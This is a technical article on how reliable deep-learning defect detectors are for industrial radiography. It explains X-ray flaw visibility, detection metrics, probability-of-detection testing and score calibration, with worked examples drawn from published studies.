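# Reliability and operator trust in deep-learning defect detectors for industrial X-ray inspection

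## How X-ray inspection works and what a defect detector adds

Industrial radiography is a non-destructive testing method that uses X-rays or gamma rays to show the inside of a part. Aerospace, nuclear and automotive manufacturers use it to inspect castings and welds for pores, cracks and other flaws below the surface. A trained operator reads the resulting image, called a radiograph, and judges whether the part is good enough. In recent years, developers have trained neural networks to mark suspected defects in these images, usually with a box around each one and a score between 0 and 1. How far an operator can rely on these marks depends partly on the network and partly on the image, which can hide a dangerous flaw and show a harmless one clearly.

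### How a radiograph comes about

An X-ray tube fires electrons at a metal target, the anode. According to TWI, a British welding research organisation, about 1% of the energy leaves the anode as X-rays and the rest turns into heat. The tube voltage limits how much metal the beam can penetrate. 150 kV is enough for about 30 mm of steel or 80 mm of aluminium, and 300 kV is enough for about 80 mm of steel.

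The part absorbs some of the beam. For X-rays of a single energy that cross a thickness $x$ of uniform metal, the intensity on the far side is

$I = I_0 e^{-\mu x}$

where $I_0$ is the intensity going in and $\mu$ is the attenuation coefficient, which is larger for dense metals and for heavy elements. A cavity shortens the path through metal, so more radiation arrives behind it. Take $\mu$ = 0.2 per millimetre, a round figure of the right order for steel. A pore 1 mm deep then raises the transmitted intensity by a factor of $e^{0.2}$, or 22%. The real contrast is lower, because the formula leaves out scattered radiation, which lays a haze over the whole image.

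Film darkens more where more radiation reaches it. Many plants have replaced film with computed radiography, in which a laser scans a reusable phosphor plate, or with detector arrays that produce a digital image directly. In *Automated defect detection in digital radiography of aerospace welds using deep learning*, Tyystjärvi, Virkkunen and colleagues (2022) consider the three kinds of image similar enough to analyze with the same computer vision methods.

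A radiograph adds up everything along each ray. *Welding* (CEN, 2023) illustrates the effect with specimens that have the same number of pores per unit of volume but differ up to sixfold in thickness. The thicker specimens look more porous. X-ray computed tomography (CT) avoids this by taking many radiographs from different angles and computing how strongly each point in the part absorbs X-rays. This separates flaws that overlap in a single view and gives their depth, but it requires many exposures per part. *Computer Vision on X-ray Data in Industrial Production and Security Applications* (Rafiei, Raitoharju and Iosifidis, 2022) reports that CT is widely used on 3D-printed metal parts, where most automated methods process the volume either slice by slice or as a whole.

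### What the flaws look like

Gas pores form when gas dissolved in the molten metal comes out as the metal cools. They are easy to recognize. *T.O. 33B-1-1*, a US military inspection manual, describes them as smooth, dark spots, round or elongated, that appear alone or in clusters. Shrinkage forms where too little liquid metal is available while the casting solidifies. It leaves irregular, branching or sponge-like cavities, which the manual likens to a honeycomb or a mottled pattern.

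Inclusions are foreign matter such as sand, slag or oxide. An inclusion appears lighter than the surrounding metal if it absorbs more X-rays and darker if it absorbs less. Sand, for example, absorbs less than steel but can absorb more than a magnesium alloy. This can explain why the military manual describes inclusions as lighter than their surroundings, while Valve Magazine (2013) describes sand and slag in steel castings as darker. In welds, according to TWI, slag appears dark, while tungsten particles from the welding electrode appear as bright white specks.

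If a crack shows up at all, it appears as a jagged, often very faint line. NCPWB (2016), a US pipe-welding bureau, notes that it can also look like a tail on a pore or an inclusion.

### Why some flaws hardly show

The formula above explains most of the difficulty with cracks. A flaw's visibility depends on how much metal it removes from the ray's path, and for a crack that depends almost entirely on its direction. Georgiou and Schneider (2002), in *Radiography of Thin Section Welds*, made test welds with deliberate flaws, radiographed them, and then cut them open to measure the flaws. In one flaw, the weld metal had not fused with the adjacent metal, leaving a gap about 3 mm tall, typically 0.02 mm wide, and tilted by 23 degrees.

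With $\mu$ = 0.2 per millimetre again, a ray running along this flaw would gain about 80% in intensity, but only over a strip 0.02 mm wide. The X-ray source is not a point, so edges blur, and a blur 0.2 mm wide would reduce the gain to about 8%. A ray at 23 degrees to the plane of the flaw crosses only 0.02/sin 23°, or 0.05 mm, of empty space, and gains 1%. If the flaw lay parallel to the image plane, the gain would be 0.4%, which is easily lost in noise. These figures are idealised, but the experimental results show the same trend. Two qualified interpreters read 144 radiographs in which 13 such flat flaws were in view a total of 284 times. Detection became harder with thicker metal, a larger angle between beam and flaw, and a narrower opening.

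An annex to ISO's *Non-destructive testing of welds* (2021) rates pores, shrinkage and solid inclusions as readily detectable, but describes the reliable detection of all cracks as limited. It also states that radiography will probably not reveal missing fusion at the side wall of a weld unless the beam runs along that wall. The same standard allows pores up to a certain size but no cracks at all, so the stricter limit applies to the defect that is harder to detect. Using a NASA standard, Tyystjärvi and colleagues put the minimum detectable crack length at 3.8 mm for parts 2.72 mm thick.

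Changes in wall thickness can also hide a flaw. Where a wall steps from 5 to 10 mm, the transmitted intensity falls to 37% of its value at 5 mm, a change many times larger than a small flaw causes. The same pore therefore has quite different grey values on the two sides of the step, so the operator can't rely on absolute brightness to find it. In the aerospace welds that Tyystjärvi and colleagues studied, the contrast of some flaws barely exceeded the noise.

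### Too many grey values for the eye

A 12-bit digital radiograph can record 4,096 grey values and a 14-bit one 16,384, while an ordinary monitor shows 256. High-end monitors for radiologists show 1,024 or more, but Tyystjärvi and colleagues cite an estimate that the human eye can distinguish only about 900.

A 256-shade monitor displaying a whole 14-bit range shows 64 neighbouring values as one shade. A flaw that differs from its surroundings by 40 values may therefore be invisible, although the file contains it. The operator can reveal it by spreading the 256 shades over a narrow range, such as the values from 6,000 to 6,255. Everything below that range then appears black and everything above it white, so a region a few millimetres thicker needs a new setting. On a part with uneven walls, the operator repeats this area by area, while also zooming in and out. A neural network has an advantage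 here because it processes the values in the file directly, provided that the software preparing the image does not first compress the range to 8 bits.

### From indication to verdict

A mark in the image is at first only an indication, a response that needs interpretation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nondestructive Examination (NDE) Technology and Codes Student Manual* sorts indications into false ones, such as a scratch or crease in the film; nonrelevant ones, which come from the known shape of the part; and true discontinuities in the material. Marks that are not defects can closely resemble them. Tyystjärvi and colleagues show an imaging plate edge that resembles a large cavity, and lead letters with holes that resemble pores.

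A real flaw is a defect in the strict sense only if it exceeds the acceptance limit. ISO sets three acceptance levels for welds in steel, nickel and titanium, with level 1 the strictest. A single pore may measure at most 0.2 times the weld thickness at level 1, 0.3 times at level 2 and 0.4 times at level 3, with absolute caps of 3, 4 and 5 mm respectively. In a weld 10 mm thick, a 2.5 mm pore therefore fails level 1 but passes level 2. Neighbouring flaws count as one if the gap between them is smaller than the longer dimension of the smaller flaw. Two 1.5 mm pores in the same weld, 1 mm apart, would each pass level 1 alone, but together they count as a flaw 4 mm long, so the weld fails that level.

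The procedure for steel castings is looser. The operator compares the radiograph with reference images published by the standards body ASTM, which are graded from 1 to 5 for gas, inclusions and shrinkage, and picks the closest level. Purchasers specify the level they will accept, such as "Level 2 or better". *Analysis of ASTM X-Ray Shrinkage Rating for Steel Castings* (Carlson, Ou and colleagues, 2000) collected seven ratings for each of 128 radiographs. All seven ratings agreed on the shrinkage level for 17% of the images, mostly of castings that were either completely sound or very bad. For 35% of the images, the ratings fell on both sides of "Level 1 or better", so some radiographers would have accepted the casting and others rejected it. The two radiographers who rated every image twice reversed their own verdict on 10 to 15% of them. The study is old and covers only shrinkage on film,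 but *A comprehensive review of welding defect recognition from X-ray images* (Wang, Zscherpel and colleagues, 2025) still calls visual evaluation of welds inefficient and inconsistent. This inconsistency matters for detectors too, because most of them learn from marks that people drew.

### One image through a detector

Software can analyse a radiograph at different levels of detail. Classification gives the whole image one label, such as "defective" or "sound", and leaves the operator to locate any defect. Box detection draws a rectangle around each suspected defect and names its type. Segmentation assigns every pixel to a class, which traces the outline of any suspected defect.

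The choice between classification, bounding boxes and segmentation affects what an operator can check. Tyystjärvi and colleagues point out that a classifier may reach the right answer from the wrong feature, such as a scratch next to a crack, whereas a segmentation mask would expose the mistake by covering the scratch. A bounding box shows where a flaw is but gives little of the shape information needed to apply acceptance rules. A 10 mm crack that runs diagonally gets a box of about 7 by 7 mm, which would fit a large cavity equally well. The group therefore chose segmentation. Their software fitted a circle around each marked area to measure it in millimetres, merged close neighbours, flagged narrow shapes as possible cracks, and drew white circles around unacceptable flaws and black circles around acceptable ones.

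Box detectors are nonetheless common. A typical one first rescales the grey values and cuts large radiographs into overlapping patches, because networks take much smaller images than X-ray systems deliver. The first layer of the network slides small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, over each patch. At each position, a 3 by 3 filter multiplies the nine values beneath it by nine weights and adds up the results. One filter may give a high value at edges and another at small dark spots. Later layers combine these values over wider areas to produce a coarse grid of features, in which each cell holds a list of numbers summarising one region of the image. Training adjusts the weights until the output fits the labelled examples.

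The network uses the features to compute candidate boxes, often thousands per image. Each box has four numbers for its position and size, and a score for each type of defect. The widely used YOLO detectors do this in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them. Each score starts as an unbounded number $z$, which many designs convert to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a raw value of −0.12 becomes 0.47.

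A detector usually proposes several boxes for the same flaw, and most detectors remove the extras by non-maximum suppression. The software keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same type that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Overlap is usually measured as intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. With a limit of 0.5, two 40 by 40 pixel boxes offset sideways by 3 pixels have an overlap of 0.86, so the software deletes one. Two 6 by 6 pixel boxes with the same offset have an overlap of only 0.33, so both stay and one small pore is counted twice. In dense clusters, the software can make the opposite error and delete a real pore's box because it overlaps a neighbour's. Some newer detectors learn to give one box per object and skip this step.

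In the last step, the display shows only the boxes that score above a threshold chosen by the developer or the plant. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false calls.

### A box with the score 0.47

Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.4 examines a radiograph of a weld and draws one small box near the weld's edge, labelled "pore" with a score of 0.47. At a threshold of 0.5, the operator would have seen no box. The box shows the operator where to look, which is useful in an image with thousands of grey values, but the operator has to decide how much to trust it without three pieces of information.

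The output does not show why the detector marked a region. The box looks the same whether the network reacted to a round dark spot with soft edges, as a pore would produce, or to the hole in a lead letter.

The score of 0.47 also does not show how often such a mark is right. It is a weighted sum of features, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, and can be read as "right in 47 of 100 cases" only if someone has compared scores with outcomes and found that they agree. Even then, it would describe the marks the detector makes, not the probability of detection, which is the chance that the detector finds a flaw of a given size.

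Finally, the output does not show whether the detector fails on a given radiograph. The wall may be thicker than in the training images, or the flaw may be of a kind that was rare in those images. Of some 3,500 flaws that Tyystjärvi and colleagues marked in their data, nine were cracks, four from production and five made for the purpose. A detector computes scores for unfamiliar images in the same way as for familiar ones, and if it misses a crack, the operator sees no box or score for it.

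## How often detectors find defects, and how that is measured

Testers measure how often a detector misses flaws by running it on images whose flaws are already known and counting the misses. Machine-learning researchers usually report one average over a whole set of images, while inspection engineers ask how large a flaw must be before the inspection finds it reliably. A detector can have an excellent average and still miss too many small cracks to be fit for parts where they matter.

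### Precision, recall and overlap

Suppose a test set contains 100 labelled flaws, and a detector draws 120 boxes, 90 of which each lie on a different flaw. Its recall, the share of real flaws that it marks, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its marks that are real flaws, is 90/120, or 75%. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in a single number:

$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.90}{0.75 + 0.90} = 0.82$

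All three values depend on the score threshold. To avoid choosing a threshold, researchers rank all the boxes by score, work down the list, and record precision and recall after each box. The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision for one type of flaw. The mean over all types is the mean average precision, or mAP.

These measures need a rule for when a box counts as a hit. A common rule requires an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with the labelled box, so even a slight offset can disqualify a box around a small flaw. If a 6 by 6 pixel box sits 3 pixels to the side of a labelled box of the same size, the evaluation records both a miss and a false call, although the box would have led an operator to the right spot. Tyystjärvi and colleagues describe a similar problem with clusters, where one mark can correctly span two close pores and still overlap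 poorly with each. They therefore counted any overlap as a hit.

In *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026) used a rule of intermediate strictness for cracks in photographs, counting a crack as found if the overlap was at least 0.2 or if one box covered at least 80% of the other. Lenient rules also have a weakness, because a single mark covering half a weld would count as finding every flaw inside it. A test with such a rule also needs to check how accurately the detector measures what it finds.

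A detector's score depends on the rule for counting a detection as correct. In *Automated Defect Recognition of Castings defects using Neural Networks*, García Pérez, Gómez Silva and de la Escalera Hueso (2022) report an mAP of 94.2% at an overlap of 0.5 on radiographs of aluminium castings, which they consider similar to expected human performance. That figure doesn't show how large the missed flaws were, or how many false calls an operator would see at the threshold in use.

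### What an average recall can hide

A detector that missed all nine cracks in the aerospace weld data of Tyystjärvi and colleagues but found every other defect would have a recall of 3,491/3,500, or 99.7%. Mean average precision would reveal the missed cracks only if the evaluation treated cracks as a separate type, rather than grouping everything as "defect". A score of 100% for pores and 0% for cracks would then average to 50%.

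Average recall can also hide the size of the missed flaws. Two detectors that each miss 50 of 1,000 flaws both have a recall of 95%, even if one misses only pores so small that every acceptance standard allows them and the other misses the 50 largest cavities. A developer can raise recall by testing the same detector on larger flaws.

Precision depends on how common flaws are. A detector with 95% recall that makes one false mark per ten radiographs would make 95 correct marks and 10 false ones on 100 test images with one flaw each, for a precision of 90%. In a plant where only one radiograph in 100 has a flaw, the detector would behave the same way on any given image but make about one correct mark for every ten false ones, so its precision would fall to 9%.

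Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can mislead even more because it counts every sound region that the detector correctly leaves unmarked. Kompanets and colleagues cite a trial on concrete bridges in which an algorithm was about 90% accurate but classified most surface irregularities as cracks.

### Probability of detection

Inspection engineers keep size in the result. In a hit/miss test, they record the size $a$ of each known flaw and whether the inspection found it. They then fit a curve for the probability of detection (POD), here written $p$. The standard model is a logistic regression:

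$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log a$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of a hit, and $\beta_1$ determines how steeply the curve rises. If $a_{50}$ is the size at which the inspection finds half the flaws, the odds at size $a$ are $(a/a_{50})^{\beta_1}$. With $a_{50}$ = 0.3 mm and $\beta_1$ = 5, a flaw of 0.6 mm has odds of $2^5$, or 32 to 1, which is a POD of 97%. At 0.15 mm the odds are 1 to 32, and the POD is 3%. The curve reaches 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, at 0.47 mm, which engineers call the a90.

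Software finds $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ by searching for the values that make the recorded hits and misses most probable. It calculates that probability by multiplying together $p$ for every flaw found and $1-p$ for every flaw missed.

A different sample of flaws would give a slightly different curve, so engineers also compute a lower confidence bound. Kompanets and colleagues do this by collecting all pairs of $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ that fit the data nearly as well as the best pair. At each size, the lowest of the resulting curves is the bound. The bound reaches 90% at a90/95, the flaw size for which the test has shown a POD of 90% with 95% confidence. When a test includes few flaws, the bound lies far below the fitted curve, so even a good detector gets a large a90/95. A US military handbook recommends at least 60 flaws for a hit/miss test, according to Tyystjärvi and colleagues. Aerospace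 companies commonly require a stated a90/95 before they approve an inspection.

POD does not count false calls, so a detector that marked every square millimetre of a part would have a POD of 100% at every flaw size. Engineers therefore report the POD curve together with a false-call rate, which is the number of false calls divided by the number of opportunities to make one. An opportunity might be a casting, an image or a centimetre of weld, so false-call rates from two studies are comparable only if both use the same unit.

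The model also assumes that flaws become steadily harder to find as they shrink. This is reasonable for pores but less so for cracks, whose visibility depends heavily on their direction. A POD curve for cracks therefore averages over the crack directions in the test, and it applies to production parts only if their cracks run in a similar mix of directions.

### Twenty-nine hits out of twenty-nine

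Engineers can also test a detector at one flaw size without fitting a curve. They take 29 flaws of that size, and if the detector finds all of them, they have shown a POD of at least 90% with 95% confidence. The reasoning runs backwards from a detector that is only just good enough. If its true POD were exactly 90%, the chance of finding all 29 would be

$0.9^{29} = 0.047$

or just under 5%. A worse detector would have an even smaller chance. With 28 flaws, the figure would be 0.052, which is slightly too high. If the engineers want to allow one miss, they need 46 flaws and 45 hits.

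The test is hard to pass. A detector with a true POD of 95% has a 23% chance ($0.95^{29}$) of finding all 29 flaws and passing. Even at a true POD of 98%, the chance is only 56%. A failed test may mean that the sample was too small to show how good the detector is.

The calculation assumes that the 29 flaws are independent. Pores in the same casting share an alloy, an exposure and often a wall thickness, so if the detector finds one, it will probably find the others. Running the same image through the network 29 times would add no information, since a trained network normally gives the same output each time.

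By the same arithmetic, even if the network of Tyystjärvi and colleagues had found all four of their production cracks, the result would have shown with 95% confidence only that the POD was at least 47%, because $0.47^4$ is about 0.05.

### A network tested on aerospace welds

In 2022, Tyystjärvi and colleagues measured their segmentation network by probability of detection (POD), false calls and sizing error, while similar studies mostly reported mean average precision (mAP) or related scores. They used 223 radiographs of aerospace welds, taken on phosphor plates, in which most flaws were small pores.

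To get more training examples, they made "virtual flaws" with software that cut a real flaw out of its background, rotated or stretched it, added noise, and inserted it into a flawless stretch of weld. The method came from ultrasonic testing. In *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*, Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019) produced 20,000 training images from three cracks in one pipe weld. They also copied flawless sections from one place to another and recorded where, to check whether the network had only learned to spot traces of copying.

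For the radiographs, the weld group made five cracks in sample plates and implanted copies in the weld images, so that cracks made up 5% of all virtual flaws. They kept the four production cracks out of training. The network was a fairly small U-net, a design from biomedical imaging, with 1.7 million adjustable weights. It worked on patches of 512 by 512 pixels, which the software first shrank to half their width and height. To keep tiny pores from vanishing as the patches shrank, the software inverted the image and kept the brightest pixel in each block of four.

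The group compared three training recipes. The standard recipe varied whole patches by rotation, cropping, noise and changes of brightness. The second used virtual flaws, and the third drew half its examples from each of the other two. For each recipe, they trained five networks, each time holding back a different fifth of the images for testing, which contained about 500 flaws. They repeated this with progressively less training data. The table gives the worst a90/95 among the five networks, in millimetres.

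| Share of training data | Labelled flaws in it | Standard | Virtual flaws | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,711–1,825 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 347–512 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 73–159 | 1.83 | 1.11 | 0.72 |
| 1.5% | 7–26 | 1.44 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

With all the data, even the worst network from the combined recipe reached 0.60 mm. Virtual flaws made little difference to the best networks, but they prevented the worst failures when examples were scarce. The five combined networks made between 0.03 and 0.12 false calls per centimetre of weld, or roughly one every 8 to 33 cm. Counting false calls across the whole image, not just the weld, raised the rate to between 0.23 and 0.46. The average error in measured size was about 0.1 mm.

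The network with the lowest a90/95 in the study, 0.39 mm, was trained on only 13 labelled flaws. It would rank first by a90/95 alone, but it made 0.65 false calls per centimetre on the weld, more than five times the highest rate with full data.

The 0.60 mm figure is based only on flaws that a person had marked on the same radiographs, so any flaw the annotator could not see was left out of the test. Georgiou and Schneider, by contrast, cut their test welds open to find out what flaws they contained. The a90/95 from the aerospace welds therefore describes how well the network finds flaws that people can see in the image, and the POD of the whole inspection, from X-ray source to verdict, may be lower.

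The figure is also limited because it applies essentially only to pores. For this reason, the group called their comparison with NASA's minimum detectable crack length of 3.8 mm only indicative. They show one large crack that the standard network missed and both networks trained with virtual flaws found. This is encouraging evidence for implanting cracks from other parts, but far too little for a POD curve.

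Finally, the group installed a network as an aid on an offline computer at the inspection site, and three people involved in the inspection compared its marks with their own analysis. The marks matched the users' expectations fairly well, and the flaws it missed were small and acceptable. However, the software deliberately left the smallest flaws unmarked, so users could not tell whether the network had missed a pore or the software had hidden it. They also thought that false calls beside the weld could become distracting over a longer period. With three participants and no measured detection rates, the trial provides little evidence about whether the aid improved inspections.

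### POD studies from 2026

Two studies from 2026 address the shortage of cracks and the lack of comparison with human inspectors, though neither tests a network on radiographs. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, simulated radiographs of a weld with 105 cracks of random depth, width and position. Because they placed every crack themselves, they knew where the cracks were without labelling the images. Five inspectors read all the images twice, in random order, and the analysis separated variation between cracks, between inspectors and between repeated readings. Differences between cracks had the largest effect, and differences between inspectors had a smaller but appreciable one.

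This suggests that a detector test should include a greater variety of cracks before adding repeated readings. The group also chose many cracks close to the limit of visibility, where a hit or a miss gives the most information about the curve. Raw recall on such a set would be low by design, which is another reason not to compare recall between test sets. The simulation covers only open cracks that reach the surface, so its results do not extend to tight or buried ones.

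Kompanets and colleagues fitted POD curves to a Faster R-CNN detector using 239 photographs of steel bridges with known crack lengths, and compared the curves with two existing estimates for human visual inspection. The network did better than both estimates for cracks shorter than 150 mm. But the crack lengths came from marks that inspectors had drawn on the steel, so the test includes only cracks that a person had already found, and the marks may have helped the network find them. X-ray researchers could use the same method to compare a detector with its operators, but they would need flaws that neither had found beforehand, such as implanted or simulated ones.

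### Small datasets and related images

Most manufacturers keep their radiographs private, so researchers often compare detectors on public collections. The best known is GDXray, which contains 2,727 images of castings and 88 of welds. In 2022, Tyystjärvi and colleagues knew of no other public database for industrial radiography. Others have since appeared, including RIAWELC, a collection of weld images in four categories, but the 2025 review by Wang and colleagues still covers techniques for coping with small datasets.

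Cutting images into patches can make a small collection look large. Lindgren and Zach (2022), in *Industrial X-ray Image Analysis with Deep Neural Networks*, used 34 of the GDXray weld images. They drew 27,454 patches of defect-free weld from the training images, then rotated and mirrored them to get 164,724. These patches still come from fewer than 34 images, so they cover no more alloys, machines and welders than those images do.

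Researchers can also tune a model to a small public dataset. García Pérez and colleagues raised their model's mAP on the GDXray castings from 75% to 94.2% by adjusting its main settings. The scores they cite for earlier methods on GDXray range from 71% to 95.7%. Changing the settings can therefore shift a score by nearly as much as the gap between the lowest and highest published results, so a difference of one or two points is weak evidence that one design is better than another.

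The measured detection rate also depends on how researchers divide the images into training and test sets. Casting inspections often produce a series of radiographs of one part, taken as a machine turns it. Suppose a dataset has 20 parts with 40 views each, and a program randomly assigns 80% of the 800 images to training. Each part then has about 32 views in the training set and 8 in the test set. The test images show the same pores as the training images, turned by a few degrees, so the network can score well by recognising the part. Its score would overstate how well it detects defects in castings it has never seen.

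Splitting by part avoids this but leaves only four independent parts to test on. Lindgren and Zach split their data by whole weld image, so no test patch came from a weld seen in training. To measure how much a random split inflates a score, researchers would have to train the same network under both kinds of split. Without that comparison, a high score from a random split of a series is weak evidence that the network will perform well on new parts.

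Even a careful split between training and test data tests a detector only on the kind of part in the dataset. Tyystjärvi and colleagues kept each radiograph entirely in one set or the other, but all the radiographs came from the same inspection case. Their a90/95 therefore applies only to those welds, and a different component would need its own test.

### Labels on which experts disagree

The radiographers who rated steel castings for Carlson and colleagues often disagreed, and García Pérez and colleagues note that two experts may classify the same defect differently. Every measure described so far is nevertheless calculated as if the labels were correct.

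Labelling errors limit the score that an accurate detector can achieve. Suppose annotators mark 1,000 spots, of which 50 are only noise, and overlook 50 real flaws. A perfect detector would mark the 950 real flaws they found and the 50 they missed. Measured against their labels, its precision and recall would both be 95%. A network that scored 99% on this test would have learned to copy the annotators' mistakes, which is possible if the same people labelled the training images.

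In the aerospace welds, the doubtful cases were mostly tiny. Tyystjärvi and colleagues show a very small pore that the annotator marked but none of their networks found, and they do not decide which was right, since the spot could be noise. They attribute many of the false calls on the weld to this uncertainty, which also makes the lower end of a POD curve unreliable. Their curves do not fall to zero at a flaw size of zero, because hits and misses are poorly separated among the smallest flaws. The uncertainty had less effect on the larger flaws, which decide whether a part passes.

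Makers of medical datasets reduce the problem by having several experts label each image or by marking uncertain cases. For welds, cutting the part open could resolve the uncertainty, but the group considered this infeasible for thousands of tiny pores.

### Different X-ray conditions and new kinds of flaw

A measured POD holds only as long as the inspection stays the same. Lindgren and Zach's list of things that must not change unnoticed includes the material, part shape, manufacturing process and flaw types. A few experiments show how much such changes can affect POD.

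Andriiashen, van Liere and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the effect of X-ray scattering for data generation*, studied scattered radiation, which many simulators leave out because it takes so long to compute. They simulated cylinders of plastic, aluminium and iron, each with one cavity, then trained one network on images with scatter and another on images without it, and tested both on images with scatter. The network trained without scatter reliably detected cavities larger than 1.3 mm, and including scatter in training reduced this size by less than 5%. Where scattered radiation was between one and five times as strong as the direct beam, the difference reached 15%, or about 0.4 mm. Such a loss matters little for a large casting void but is serious if the acceptance limit is close to the smallest size the network can reliably detect. Real images differ from simulated ones in more ways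 than scatter, so the total loss on moving from simulation to production could be larger.

Exposure time has a more direct effect. X-ray photons arrive at random, and a pixel that collects $N$ photons on average has a noise of about $\sqrt{N}$. With a quarter of the exposure, the noise doubles relative to the signal, so a pore's contrast that was twice the noise now only equals it. On a conveyor belt, the exposure must be much shorter than the time the part takes to move one pixel, which is one millisecond for 0.1 mm pixels and a belt speed of 100 mm per second. Speeding up the line therefore makes the images noisier.

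The same group examined this trade-off in *X-ray Image Generation as a Method of Performance Prediction for Real-Time Inspection* (Andriiashen, van Liere and colleagues, 2024), using bone fragments in chicken fillets. They added the noise expected at shorter exposures to high-quality radiographs and computed a network's POD curves on the resulting images. The curves were comparable to those from real images taken at the same settings. A plant could use this method to estimate the effect of a new exposure time before changing the line, although metal parts scatter X-rays differently and would need their own calibration. Moving a detector to another plant may change the X-ray tube, sensor, geometry and alloy at the same time, and neither experiment measured the combined effect.

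New kinds of flaw can reduce a detector's detection rate more than a change of settings does. Lindgren and Zach trained an ordinary classifier on sound and defective patches from the GDXray welds, then tested it on artificial marks with shapes absent from the training data, such as hollow circles and thin, elongated inclusions. The classifier found few of them, and the rate varied widely between three networks trained in the same way. When they added circular marks to the training data, the classifier improved on similar shapes but still did poorly on the elongated ones. It found all the types at a high rate only after they also added irregular patches cut from photographs of planes, motorbikes and flowers.

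## What the confidence score means and how it is calibrated

A POD curve describes a detector's performance over many flaws, but an operator looking at a single box sees only its score. The operator can read that score as a probability only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that boxes scored 0.8, for example, lie on real defects about 80% of the time. Networks are often poorly calibrated after ordinary training. Developers can usually improve calibration with a simple correction, but the correction is reliable only for images like those used to fit it, with a similar share of defects.

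### Why training does not produce probabilities

The usual measures of accuracy, such as mean average precision (mAP), depend only on the order of the scores. If a developer squared every score, so that 0.9 became 0.81 and 0.5 became 0.25, the boxes would keep their ranking and the mAP would not change. The old and new scores cannot both be correct probabilities, so a high mAP is no evidence that a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability of a defect.

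Training also tends to push scores towards the extremes. For each training example, a typical classifier incurs a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the score it gives to the correct answer. With unlimited data, this penalty would favour accurate probabilities. If 70% of the spots with a certain appearance were pores, the average penalty would be lowest at a score of 0.7. But a training set is finite, and a large network can learn to classify every example in it correctly. After that, the penalty keeps falling as the scores approach 0 and 1. Doubling the raw value $z$ from 2.2 to 4.4 raises the score from 0.90 to 0.99 and cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.012, although the verdict stays the same. On new images, where some verdicts are wrong, such scores make the network overconfident.

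Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, calls this the usual explanation but cites findings that complicate it. Some simple classifiers are overconfident even with few adjustable weights and plenty of data, while some recent networks, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated. Network size is therefore a poor guide to calibration, which has to be measured.

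### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

To measure calibration, testers run the detector on labelled images held out from training and sort the predicted boxes into bins by score. They then compare the mean score in each bin with the share of its boxes that lie on real defects. A reliability diagram plots this share against the mean score. The points lie on the diagonal if the detector is calibrated and below it if the detector is overconfident. The table gives invented results for 200 boxes.

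| Score | Boxes | Mean score | On real defects | Share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 40 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 40 | 0.70 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 40 | 0.85 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 80 | 0.95 | 72 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes in each bin:

$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{40 \times 0.20 + 40 \times 0.20 + 40 \times 0.10 + 80 \times 0.05}{200} = 0.12$

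A box with a score of 0.47 would fall in the first row, where only 30% of the boxes lie on real defects. Some of the gaps may be due to chance. With 40 boxes, a share of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.07, so a gap of 0.20 is probably real. The gap of 0.05 in the last row is only 1.5 times its standard error.

The choice of bins affects the ECE. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that a well-trained network gives most samples a high score, so the lower bins are nearly empty and have almost no influence on the ECE. The paper therefore uses bins that each hold the same number of samples. A correct probability would help an inspector most on the doubtful boxes with middling scores.

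A low ECE can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose 100 boxes have a score of 0.80, with 90 labelled "pore" and 10 labelled "crack". If 76 of the pore labels and 4 of the crack labels are right, the bin looks perfectly calibrated, although only 40% of the crack labels are right. The same can happen between regions of an image. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) reports an ECE of 1.1% for a single correction across the whole image and 2.2% for a correction that used each box's position, yet the second gave better calibrated scores when regions were compared separately. Tyystjärvi and colleagues found that false calls on aerospace welds were much more common when the count included the area beside the weld, so a box there may deserve less trust than a box on the weld with the same score.

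A detector can have a low ECE and still be useless. If 3% of image patches contain a defect, a program that gives every patch a score of 0.03 has an ECE of zero but finds no defects. For this reason, researchers often also report the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, counted as 1 for a defect and 0 for none. But when defects are this rare, the same program has a Brier score of 0.029, close to the perfect score of 0, so neither number can replace a measure of how well the detector finds defects.

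### Temperature scaling

The most common correction divides every raw value by the same number $T$, called the temperature, before converting it to a score:

$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$

To find $T$, the developer runs the trained network on labelled images that were not used in training and records the raw value $z$ of each box and whether the box lay on a real defect. For a trial value of $T$, the software computes $p$ for every box, then adds up $\ln p$ for the boxes on real defects and $\ln(1-p)$ for the others. It repeats this with other values of $T$ and keeps the one that gives the highest sum, which is the value that makes the recorded outcomes most probable. This does not change the network's weights or the ranking of the boxes by confidence.

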